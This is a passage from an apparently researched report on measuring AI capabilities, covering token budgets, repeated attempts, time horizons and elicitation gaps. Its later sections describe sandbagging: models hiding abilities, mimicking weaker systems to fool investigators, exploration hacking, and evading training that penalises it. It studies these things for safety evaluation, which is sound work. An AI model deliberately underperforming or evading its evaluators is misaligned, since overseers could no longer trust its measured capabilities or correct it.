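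Success within k attempts is the right measure when the user can easily try again and can recognise a success. Someone looking for a weakness in a program can run the program on their own computer, let a model attack it as often as they like, and use only the attack that works. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra with its public safeguards on cost about $13.50 per reverse-engineering attempt, so three more attempts would add about $40.

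Failures hurt an attacker more on somebody else's network, where they may alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure carries a 10% chance that the defenders lock the attacker out permanently. Without lockouts, an attacker who never gave up would eventually succeed. With lockouts, the chance of ever succeeding is 0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 9%. The figure of 95% within 300 attempts no longer applies, because the attacker will rarely get close to 300 attempts.

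The chance that every attempt succeeds is the right measure when someone has to rely on each result without checking it or trying again. People who use models at work are usually in this position, and so can someone committing a crime be, for example if a plan has several stages and a mistake in any of them ruins the rest.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests how consistently models answer questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. It has 544 questions in families of four closely related variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the best of them scored 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in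 a family was enough.

The drop is somewhat larger than it would be on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. Still, the five leading models look identical when scored on answering correctly at least once, but differ by about 12 points when scored on answering correctly every time.

Measuring only whether a model succeeds within k attempts can also hide progress. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, on diagnosing the causes of faults in software systems, with three attempts at each case. The share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points from Luna to Sol. But the share solved in some attempts and not others fell from about a third to 7% or 8%, so most of the improvement was in reliability.

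The gap between the share of tasks a model solves at least once and the share it solves every time can grow when tasks get harder. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports that this gap grew from 9 to 27 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol when the tasks became compound ones. The paper also gives a hypothetical example of why an average is not enough. Two models can both succeed in 60% of attempts, but one solves the same 60% of tasks every time, while the other solves 30% every time and another 50% only sometimes. An attacker who can retry would prefer the second model, and an employer would probably prefer the first.

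### Picking the right attempt

Measuring success within k attempts assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A grader does this in a test, but a real user may have no comparable way to check.

Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of mathematics problems. At least one of 100 attempts was correct for 82.9% of the problems, and at least one of 10,000 was correct for 98.4%. They then tried to pick a single answer without knowing the solution, either by taking the most common one or by using a second model trained to score answers. The best of these methods improved only from 40.5% correct with 100 attempts to 41.4% with 10,000.

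Voting fails if a model gets a problem right 1% of the time and makes the same mistake 30% of the time, because more attempts only make it more certain that the mistake will win. Scoring has a different problem because the checker can also accept wrong answers. If 1% of attempts are correct, and a checker accepts all of those along with 5% of the wrong ones, only about one in six accepted answers will be correct, however many attempts the user makes.

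Brown and colleagues' models and selection methods date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. But choosing the correct attempt is still a problem. In the reverse-engineering tests, GPT-6 Astra produced both right and wrong solutions for 69 of the 262 tasks, and Spence and colleagues did not test whether the model or anything else could pick out the right ones without the private grader. Choosing one of the four attempts at random would give the single-attempt rate of 88%, and always choosing correctly would give 99%, so someone without the grader should expect a rate between the two.

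Some fields have good automatic checkers, such as proof checkers that reject invalid mathematical proofs and tests that programmers run on their code, but even these can go wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the software faults in their set came with tests that gave inconsistent results on the same fix. For 35 of 122 programming problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the problem set listed as correct. A model that can submit repeatedly within one run benefits from such a checker during the attempt, so "one attempt" is worth more than it seems.

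Hacking is often easy to check, since an intruder who gets into a machine usually knows it. Much of the work in making a biological weapon is harder to check. If someone asks a model for a laboratory procedure 100 times, perhaps one of the answers will be correct, but they will have to test them in a laboratory to find out which. For that person, k is the number of procedures they have the time and materials to test, however many the model can write.

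## How much does a longer run change what a model appears able to do?

Extra tokens can go toward more attempts or toward longer ones. Sometimes a modest increase in the limit on a single attempt changes the result dramatically. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an AI agent had to build simulations of power circuits. With a limit of 115,000 output tokens (the tokens a model writes, not those it reads), it passed only 1 of 48 runs because it used up the limit before writing anything. With 230,000, it passed 32 of 62. In four further runs, the instructions still gave the old limit while the software allowed the new one. All four passed, so the improvement came from the extra tokens, not from telling the agent it had more. A tester who tried only the lower limit would have reported that the model could hardly do the work.

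In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect in six models on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (jobs done by typing commands into a computer), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), HealthBench (replies to medical questions, scored against doctors' criteria) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many academic subjects). The models were three successive releases from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made five runs at every task under each of two conditions. In one, the system told the model whether each answer it submitted was correct, and in the other, only that its answer had been saved.

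Adding AISI's earlier results from two hacking tests brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. Every model in the main experiment used the same plain scaffold, so McFadyen and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the capability that more tokens can elicit.

### A curve in place of a score

The researchers let each run continue up to a large limit and noted how many tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer. For run number i, success within t tokens is then

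S_i(t) = 1 if the first correct answer came within t tokens, and 0 otherwise

and the cumulative success curve is the average over all N runs:

S(t) = (S_1(t) + S_2(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N

Suppose a model attempts a task five times, with a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt, and succeeds three times, after 400,000, 3 million and 8 million tokens. Its success rate rises to 20% at 400,000 tokens, 40% at 3 million and 60% at 8 million. Testers who set the limit at 1 million tokens would have reported 20% for the same model and task.

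This method saves money because one long run supplies the result for every smaller budget. But METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests AI systems, points out in a note on measuring agents that the early part of a long run matches a short run only if the model's behaviour doesn't depend on how much budget it expects to have. People plan a job differently when they have a week than when they have a day. METR recommends telling agents their budget, and considers it unclear how much the expected budget affects their behaviour.

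The curve can also never fall, because a run still counts as a success if the model later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored the no-feedback runs by their first or last answer, success rates dropped on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse. Someone who can't tell which of a model's answers is right should expect rates closer to these lower ones.

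### What the larger limits added

The table gives the average gain, in percentage points, when McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget for each benchmark from the upper end of its usual range to their own limit. The last column divides that gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
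|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench and HealthBench both rose very little, for different reasons. TerminalBench's usual budget was already large, and the new one was only 37% larger. Per tenfold increase in budget, its scores rose about as steeply as FrontierMath's, although a slope measured over such a short range is rough. On HealthBench, a budget 625 times the usual one barely raised scores.

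SWE-Bench Pro lies between these cases. Its gain was small when the token budget not quite doubled. But the first 16 million tokens probably contributed a good deal, since AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems. Each problem is worth about 8 points, and they give a margin of 11 points either way for the average gain. The problems are public, so newer models may also have been trained on some of them.

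### Hacking and the logarithm

Before that study, AISI and the security firm Irregular had each run their private hacking tests with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (a turn is one round of the model acting and seeing the result). AISI reported that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the larger budgets than older models did.

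AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds 4 points, going from 10 million to 50 million tokens adds about 9, and adding another 9 requires 250 million. These later gains are expensive for testers, who have to run many tasks many times. The cost matters less to an attacker with one target, because the average run under the 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

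The same pattern appeared in The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that seven models released over 18 months gained up to 59% when the token budget rose from 10 million to 100 million, with no plateau. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. Mythos Preview, released two months later, averaged 22 with 100 million. Its lead of about six steps is roughly what Opus 4.6 would have gained from another tenfold increase in tokens, if each tenfold increase kept adding the same number of steps.

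AISI points out that raising a token limit also takes no particular technical skill, whereas building a better scaffold takes some expertise.

Success rates may rise with the logarithm of the token budget because of the mix of task lengths in a test. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared the time skilled people need with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve the task. The tokens grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes people ten times as long takes roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens. If a test has equal numbers of one-hour, two-hour and four-hour tasks, and so on for each doubling in length, then each doubling of the budget brings roughly one more of these groups within the model's reach. The success rate then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of the budget. The same model would produce a differently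 shaped curve on a test with a different mix of task lengths.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes two reasons a token bill can rise. The model may be doing larger jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it may be using more tokens relative to what a person would cost for the same job. The Last Ones looks mostly like a large job, since it would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. No model has yet finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens, so a failure below that budget reveals almost nothing about what the model could do with more.

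### Time horizons move with the budget

Many people follow AI progress through the time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model completes at a set success rate. Models often finish such tasks several times faster than people do. METR gives each model several runs at each of its tasks, most of them in software, and fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) writes the curve as

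P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula again, with log h as the ability, log t as the difficulty and β as the discrimination. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is half an hour.

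METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% time horizon of two hours does not mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

The formula has no term for the token budget, although the budget affects every success rate that goes into it. METR checks after each test whether the model had enough tokens, but METR (2026) concedes that the time horizon does not fully specify a budget. This matters little when agents stop improving after spending a small fraction of what a person would cost, but much more when they are still improving at a cost close to human pay.

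AISI instead fixes the limit at 2.5 million tokens for its own hacking tasks and reports the 80% time horizon. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that, within that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if they resemble AISI's test tasks. AISI knows the limit understates what models can do but keeps it so that results stay comparable over time.

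When AISI recalculated the horizons with 50 million tokens, the estimate for the most capable models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. Another recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Long tasks need more tokens, so a tight limit cuts off the longest ones first, and success on those tasks determines a strong model's horizon.

The 14-hour estimate is rough, and the evidence supports the direction of the change much better than its size. In May 2026 the longest task in the set was 12 hours, and only six tasks were eight hours or longer. Mythos Preview completed all six on every run, even with the 2.5-million limit. AISI wrote then that success rates without the limit were too high to calculate time horizons, so an estimate of 14 hours two months later must extend a fitted curve past most or all of the data. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.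 The human times are uncertain too, since many are expert estimates rather than timings, and AISI has put The Last Ones at 14 hours in one publication and 20 in others.

The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. Over the year before July 2026, AISI's fitted trend for the leading models was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. In February, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget. If that trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double about every 2.9 months. The higher budget is more relevant to a well-funded group, and McFadyen and colleagues note that the low end of the curve is informative about misuse by people with few resources, so neither trend is the single true one.

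### What newer models do with the tokens

A newer model can beat an older one by solving tasks the older one never solves, solving the same tasks more often, or solving them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. They count a task as within reach if at least two of a model's runs solve it, which makes a lucky success less likely to count. Reliability is the share of runs that solve a task within reach, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful run needs.

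They estimated how reach, reliability and efficiency changed from the oldest to the newest model on tasks of average difficulty. Reach rose on all six benchmarks they analysed, and reliability rose on all but HealthBench. (They left out The Last Ones, which is a single task.) Efficiency improved on four of the six, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. They conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability.

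The hacking results fit that conclusion less well. On AISI's 71 hacking puzzles, the share of tasks within reach rose by about 49 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest, and reliability rose by about 22 points, but the tokens needed for a success fell to about a quarter. Part of that drop could come from newer models solving a different set of puzzles, so McFadyen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 27 puzzles within every model's reach. On those, the newest model needed about 40% as many tokens as the oldest. On FrontierMath, reach rose by about 63 points and reliability by about 61, with no clear drop in the tokens needed.

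These are averages, and AISI adds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

The hacking results also show why a small fixed budget becomes less adequate over time. Older models tended to get stuck early, so a short limit missed few successes. As models get better at keeping track of their work and recovering from mistakes, more of their successes come late in a run, and a limit chosen for older models misses them.

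### Submitting again

A model can also correct itself during a single long run. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run, and after each one invited them to refine it or try something substantially different. Counting a run as successful if any answer was right, rather than only the first, raised the success rate by between 6 points (FrontierMath) and 17 points (Humanity's Last Exam).

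Telling the model whether it was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback had no clear effect on whether a run eventually succeeded on the other three benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where an outside check exists, so these gains are a better guide to hacking than to laboratory work.

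The 14-point HealthBench gain is also partly doubtful because of how the test was graded. A language model marked the answers, and its scores differed from those of two stronger models by a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues found these errors about equally often in each direction and argue that they cancel out. They would in an average of all the answers, but the test kept each run's best score, which tends to be one with an error in its favour. The problem hardly arises on Humanity's Last Exam, where the same marker wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers.

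### One long run or several short ones

Someone with a fixed number of tokens can spend them all on one run or divide them among several. If p(B) is the chance that a run with budget B solves a particular task, the formula for repeated attempts becomes, for k runs that share the budget equally,

1 − (1 − p(B/k))^k

Suppose a run of 10 million tokens has a 30% chance of success. If a run of 1 million tokens has a 5% chance, ten of them have a 40% chance of at least one success, so splitting the budget is better. If the short run has only a 2% chance, ten of them have an 18% chance, and the single long run is better. Which is better depends on how steeply the success rate rises with run length at small budgets.

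McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison with their own runs, and averaged the results over models:

| Benchmark | One run with the whole budget | Ten runs with a tenth each | Total budget at which ten runs pulled ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
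| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Short runs did best on the two question-and-answer benchmarks. On the other three, a model has to build something up over many steps, and splitting the tokens among several runs helped only when the total was close to the largest budget tested. In the extreme case of The Last Ones, dividing 100 million tokens among ten runs would leave each with 10 million, a third of the least that any model has needed to finish.

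The comparison probably favours short runs somewhat. To save tokens, the software stopped a run when a model had given three equivalent answers in a row, so many single runs ended with much of their budget unused, while each of the ten separate runs started afresh. The figures also assume that someone can recognise the successful run.

The advantage of several short runs over one long run shrank with newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Later in 2026, *Infrathon* tested agents on speeding up the software that AI systems run on, using the same number of computing hours for one long run as for two or four short ones. The long run did better in nine of 12 comparisons, including all four on tasks that involved a whole system. OpenAI's Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Anthropic's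 Claude did better with short runs on three.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found the opposite tendency on open-ended tasks such as programming contests. Agents improved quickly at first, then more slowly, and eventually did worse than if they had used the same number of tokens on independent attempts. Human contestants kept improving for longer. A long run lets a model build on its earlier work, but it also keeps the model's early mistakes in its context, and which effect is larger seems to depend on both the model and the task. Testers who want to know the most a model can do with a given budget would have to try both long runs and independent attempts.

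### When the curve goes flat

A flat curve might mean that the model has reached its limit, or that something in the test has stopped it from using the tokens. McFadyen and colleagues define a plateau by the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log10(2)

The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they call anything under 1 a plateau. A model that goes from 60% at 5 million tokens to 61% at 10 million has a slope of about 3.3, so it is still improving. If it reaches only 60.2%, the slope is about 0.7, which counts as a plateau.

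By this definition, all six models were still improving at the limit on TerminalBench, as were all ten on the hacking puzzles. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. But the software ended practically every HealthBench run because the model kept repeating its answer, and hardly any run came near the 10 million tokens allowed. The flat curve therefore describes what happens when models have nothing new to submit under this scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues list several possible causes, including a real gap in medical knowledge, a marker that could not recognise better answers, and an unsuitable scaffold, but their data can't distinguish between them.

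Testers can sometimes find out why a model's performance levels off by changing the protocol but not the model. Without feedback, Claude Opus 4 levelled off on Humanity's Last Exam before the 5-million limit. When it learned whether its answers were right, it was still improving at the limit, so the earlier plateau came from the protocol. If a plateau stays put through every change testers try, it is more likely to come from the model, but another change might still shift it.

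On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off after few steps, apparently because the attack was too hard for it. The later version of Mythos Preview also levelled off before 100 million tokens, but at a high average number of steps. This seems to conflict with AISI's statement a month earlier that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. Both could be right if the average flattens because some runs have already finished the attack while the rest are stuck at one difficult step. In that case, a larger budget might help little, though a better scaffold might help a lot.

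METR found a clearer case in which further spending stopped helping. In its July 2026 experiment, agents worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to shorten the training time of a small language model. METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes about $2,500 of human labour. Spending went past $10,000, but the agents were better value than people only up to somewhere between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR found none when it re-measured their final programs. Their best-so-far scores had risen only because measurements of training time vary by chance. METR thinks its scaffold wasted money on experiments, but doubts that a more efficient one would have raised the best result the agents reached.

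*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, puts more weight on such limits than AISI does. It reports diminishing returns and a plateau in every release period it examines. It also finds that longer runs can partly make up for a smaller model, but each tenfold saving in training computation requires about 25 times as much computation when the model is used. It agrees with AISI that stronger models gain more from each extra token on long, hard tasks.

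The best way to check whether a plateau is real is to run the test for much longer, but few testers have. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that many software benchmarks allow only about $1 to $10 per task. In its own benchmark, MirrorCode, models have to rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, and the best model in June 2026 solved 56% of the tasks. One run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. In the original study, Epoch AI allowed most attempts 1 billion tokens and set no time limit. Its current leaderboard (Epoch AI) allows 10 billion tokens but only seven days, which would have stopped the 19-day run less than halfway through.

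## How much can better prompting, tools and fine-tuning add?

Besides allowing longer runs, testers can write better prompts, build better scaffolds and fine-tune the model. Testers who do this badly will underestimate the model, and nothing in the score will tell them so. The size of the error is the elicitation gap. For a given amount of effort E, counted in money, computation and skilled labour, it is

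gap(E) = p*(E) − p_test(E)

where p_test(E) is the success rate the testers measured, and p*(E) is the highest success rate anyone could get from the same model with the same effort.

Testers can measure p_test but not p*, because p* is the maximum over every prompt, scaffold and training method possible with the same effort, including methods nobody has invented yet. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time with a plain prompt, 35% with a better scaffold and 50% after fine-tuning, all for the same effort. The plain prompt then underestimated p* by at least 30 points. The fine-tuned result could still be too low by anything from 0 to 50 points, since p* could be as high as 100%. Testing a fourth method that adds nothing wouldn't rule out a gain from a fifth.

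Small samples can make even the lower bound too high. If testers try five methods ten times each, and every method has a true success rate of 30%, the best of the five will succeed in 4.7 of its ten attempts on average. Elicitation then seems to have added 17 percentage points when it added nothing. Testers can avoid this by running the winning method again and reporting only the new results.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) again finds a substantial gain from rewording questions, but luck can also account for part of it. Five blind guesses at a four-option question have a 76% chance of including a correct one.

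Some prompts supply the ability they are supposed to reveal. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating French words into English, where it is reasonable to tell a model to imitate a professional translator but not to give it a French–English dictionary. A large fine-tuning run can also teach a model things it couldn't do before. For an estimate of danger, though, an attacker's access matters more than where the ability came from. Someone who uses a model through a company's website can change the prompt, while someone with a copy of its weights, the numbers that make it up, can also retrain it, so the same model has a higher p* for that person.

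### What extra work has added

In an early attempt to measure the gap, in 2024, evaluators tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as setting up a web server or answering questions that required research. With a simple scaffold, the raw model, trained only to predict text, solved 5% of them. OpenAI's further training raised that to 30% with the same scaffold, a gain about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

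The evaluators then improved the prompts and tools. They also had the model propose eight actions at each step and take the one a second model rated highest. The score rose to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than the simple one.

These results suggest that a developer's own training achieves most of the easy gains. But the evaluators had spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, so some of the first gain may have been available without any training. They could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service. Their tasks were also mostly harmless, and developers may have put less work into dangerous skills than into ordinary office and programming ones, which would leave outsiders more room to improve them.

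AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would have. Since fine-tuning or a new scaffold usually costs far less than training a model, this implies that a group with modest resources could get results that would otherwise require a much more expensive model. Converting the figure into percentage points on a particular test requires knowing how steeply scores on that test rise with training computation.

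In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and train further, OpenAI studied how dangerous a skilled group with millions of dollars to spend on computing could make the model (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Using its most effective training methods, OpenAI made a version that almost never refused requests, then tried to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking.

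In biology, several scores rose substantially. On one set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model did better than human experts, who scored about 20%. Harding and Sharadin would say that the released model had not attempted the questions, so this gain shows mostly that the model had become willing to try. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had built training data for that skill. On two of the biology tests, taking the most common answer from many copies of the model did not raise the score.

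The hacking results improved much less. The improvement on the hardest puzzles was within the margin of error, and every model scored zero on the simulated networks without hints. Training on successful examples, or choosing the best of several proposed actions at each step, added no more than four points. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated a curve to estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the hardest set.

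Wallace and colleagues attribute most failed hacking attempts to general faults, such as wasting time on slow commands and abandoning promising approaches too soon. Training on hacking did little to correct these faults. Newer models get stuck less often, so the small gain for gpt-oss is weak evidence about how much the same training would add to a 2026 model.

On average, the fine-tuned model scored below OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High for biological, chemical or cyber risk, even after this fine-tuning. OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

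Wallace and colleagues' estimate of the worst case is the best result that one team got with the methods it tried. They say they may have fallen short of it because their training sets were small and their scaffolds were basic. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of the model's original training data, and someone else could add it back through further training. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with rival open-weight models without fine-tuning the rivals, and so underestimated what those could do.

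### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

Normally nobody can check how much an elicitation method has missed, because nobody knows p*. Researchers can check this by making a model whose full ability they know. They train it to show that ability only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to perform like a weaker model. Then they try to recover the ability without the password, and whatever they fail to recover is the gap their method leaves.

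Greenblatt and colleagues did this with small models on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and criticism of faulty code. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used a larger model and had two teams compete. One team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged (deliberately performed below their ability) on some tests, and three were honest but had misleading habits, such as overusing double negatives. The second team had 160 hours of working time to identify the sandbaggers by reading the models' output, changing the prompts and examining the models' internal activity, then another 80 hours in which it could also train the models.

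The two studies recovered the following without the password:

| Method | How much of the hidden ability it recovered |
|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Unreliable (Taylor and colleagues) |
| Training on correct examples of the same task | All of it, from one example (Taylor and colleagues). Nearly all of it on programming and mathematics from a few examples, and on multiple-choice questions from a few hundred, but less on criticism of code (Greenblatt and colleagues) |
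| Training on poor examples of the same task | Only part of it, however many examples (Greenblatt and colleagues) |
| Training on examples of other tasks | Usually most of it if the model was also hiding its ability on those tasks (Greenblatt and colleagues), but little or none if it was not (both studies) |
| Rewarding correct answers, without giving examples | Most of it if the model already got enough answers right, otherwise little or none (Greenblatt and colleagues) |
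| Training the model to stop refusing | Ineffective (Taylor and colleagues) |

A single worked example can't teach a model mathematics, so a large improvement after one example shows that the ability was already there. After thousands of examples, it is much harder to tell whether training revealed an ability or taught it.

The second team in the contest still lost. In the first phase it classified one model out of five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. When it could train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on an example restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it also improved some honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

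This failure matters less for estimating risk than for catching deception. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well the model can perform, whatever the reason for its earlier score. If an honest model improves after one example, the training has closed part of an ordinary elicitation gap. The company would need to know the reason for the earlier score to trust the model's behaviour in other tests or to use the model for safety work.

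Tasks for which nobody can write a good example are a more serious problem. The designers of a simulated network know at least one way through it, so they could show a model how to complete the attack, but nobody could do that for an attack beyond the ability of any human expert. The obvious alternative is to train with rewards, which only works if the model sometimes succeeds. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to produce random text unless it saw the password, much like Harding and Sharadin's UNIFORM, training with rewards recovered none of its hidden ability. A model that sandbagged on purpose might also avoid ever succeeding.

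It is also unclear how closely the password models resemble a model that sandbags for its own reasons. In very small models, Greenblatt and colleagues found that an ability hidden from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to recover as one hidden by later fine-tuning. Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from password models than from models that sandbag because of their goals. However, a model that reasons in writing about whether to sandbag might reveal that it is doing so, which the password models had no opportunity to do.

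### When elicitation can put a ceiling on risk

A company that wants to call a model safe needs an upper bound on what people could do with it, but each successful elicitation experiment gives only a lower bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains how testers might get an upper bound. They choose stand-ins at least as dangerous as the people or model they are worried about, and measure what the stand-ins achieve. This gives an upper bound for those people under those conditions, which is a much weaker claim than an upper bound on p* for everyone.

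For human attackers, Redwood Research gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone terrorists likely to misuse a model and are probably better at getting results from it. If the contractors can't make the model dangerous, the terrorists probably can't either. Better scaffolds will appear later, but a company that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the tests and respond. It can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and Redwood Research doubts that any team could stand in for the entire machine-learning research community.

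The number of people searching can matter more than their skill. Suppose each of 20 testers has a 2% chance of discovering a powerful new technique, while each of 5,000 outsiders has a 0.1% chance. The chance that at least one tester finds it is 33%, and the chance that at least one outsider does is 99%. Outsiders with no bad intent add to the risk too, because a criminal can use a technique that a hobbyist has published.

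Models that might sandbag are harder to evaluate. One of the two approaches Redwood Research describes is to prompt a version of the model trained to help with every request. That training should expose and remove many causes of poor performance, including reluctance to cause harm. It might not correct a model that sandbags only on a few strategically important tests, so the developer has to argue separately that this is unlikely. Redwood Research suggests checking whether the model can come up with a sandbagging strategy, whether its scores fall below the trend of earlier models, and whether it fails surprisingly easy tasks.

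Those checks look weaker now than when Redwood Research proposed them. Redwood judged that models then were not capable enough for targeted sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues cite later research in which leading models recognised tests, behaved differently in them and adjusted their performance to resemble a weaker system's. In the contest, the sandbaggers' mistakes looked so much like a weaker model's that people searching for the sandbaggers failed to identify them.

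The other approach is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. Redwood Research's argument for this assumes that a model that would sandbag on the test would also sandbag during training, that training penalises sandbagging, and that the penalty removes it.

The first assumption can fail because there are few tasks to train on. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the rest. If the model sandbags only when asked to collude with other AI systems, and that task is in the test half, the training does not address the sandbagging. A model may also be able to tell that it did not write the examples it is trained to copy. It could then imitate them faithfully during training and still sandbag when it produces its own text.

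Training may not penalise sandbagging if the model is better at the task than the people who supply the examples or judge its answers. Imitating them could hold it back, and they might not recognise its best work. This can happen even when the model is less capable than they are overall. Redwood Research mentions a test of AI research skills in which agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did, so agents that learned to work like the humans might have done worse.

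Training can also fail to remove sandbagging that it penalises. There may be too few examples, or the model may sandbag so rarely that the penalty has almost no effect. Some abilities might develop only during a very long task, where they are hard to train. A model could also avoid trying the strategies that would be rewarded, which researchers call exploration hacking. Redwood Research thinks people could often prevent this by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does. Redwood worries more about mundane failures, such as too few examples, than about a model resisting its training.

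The password experiments provide some evidence on these assumptions. One correct example was enough to remove the sandbagging in the contest, which supports the idea that training removes what it penalises. Training on tasks where the models had not been sandbagging had no effect, so the choice of training tasks matters a great deal. Such experiments can't reveal abilities beyond the level researchers already know about. Redwood Research suggests adding a safety margin for imperfect elicitation, but there is little data for setting one. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and a single team of investigators are too few for any numerical guarantee.

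### Testing under an attacker's conditions

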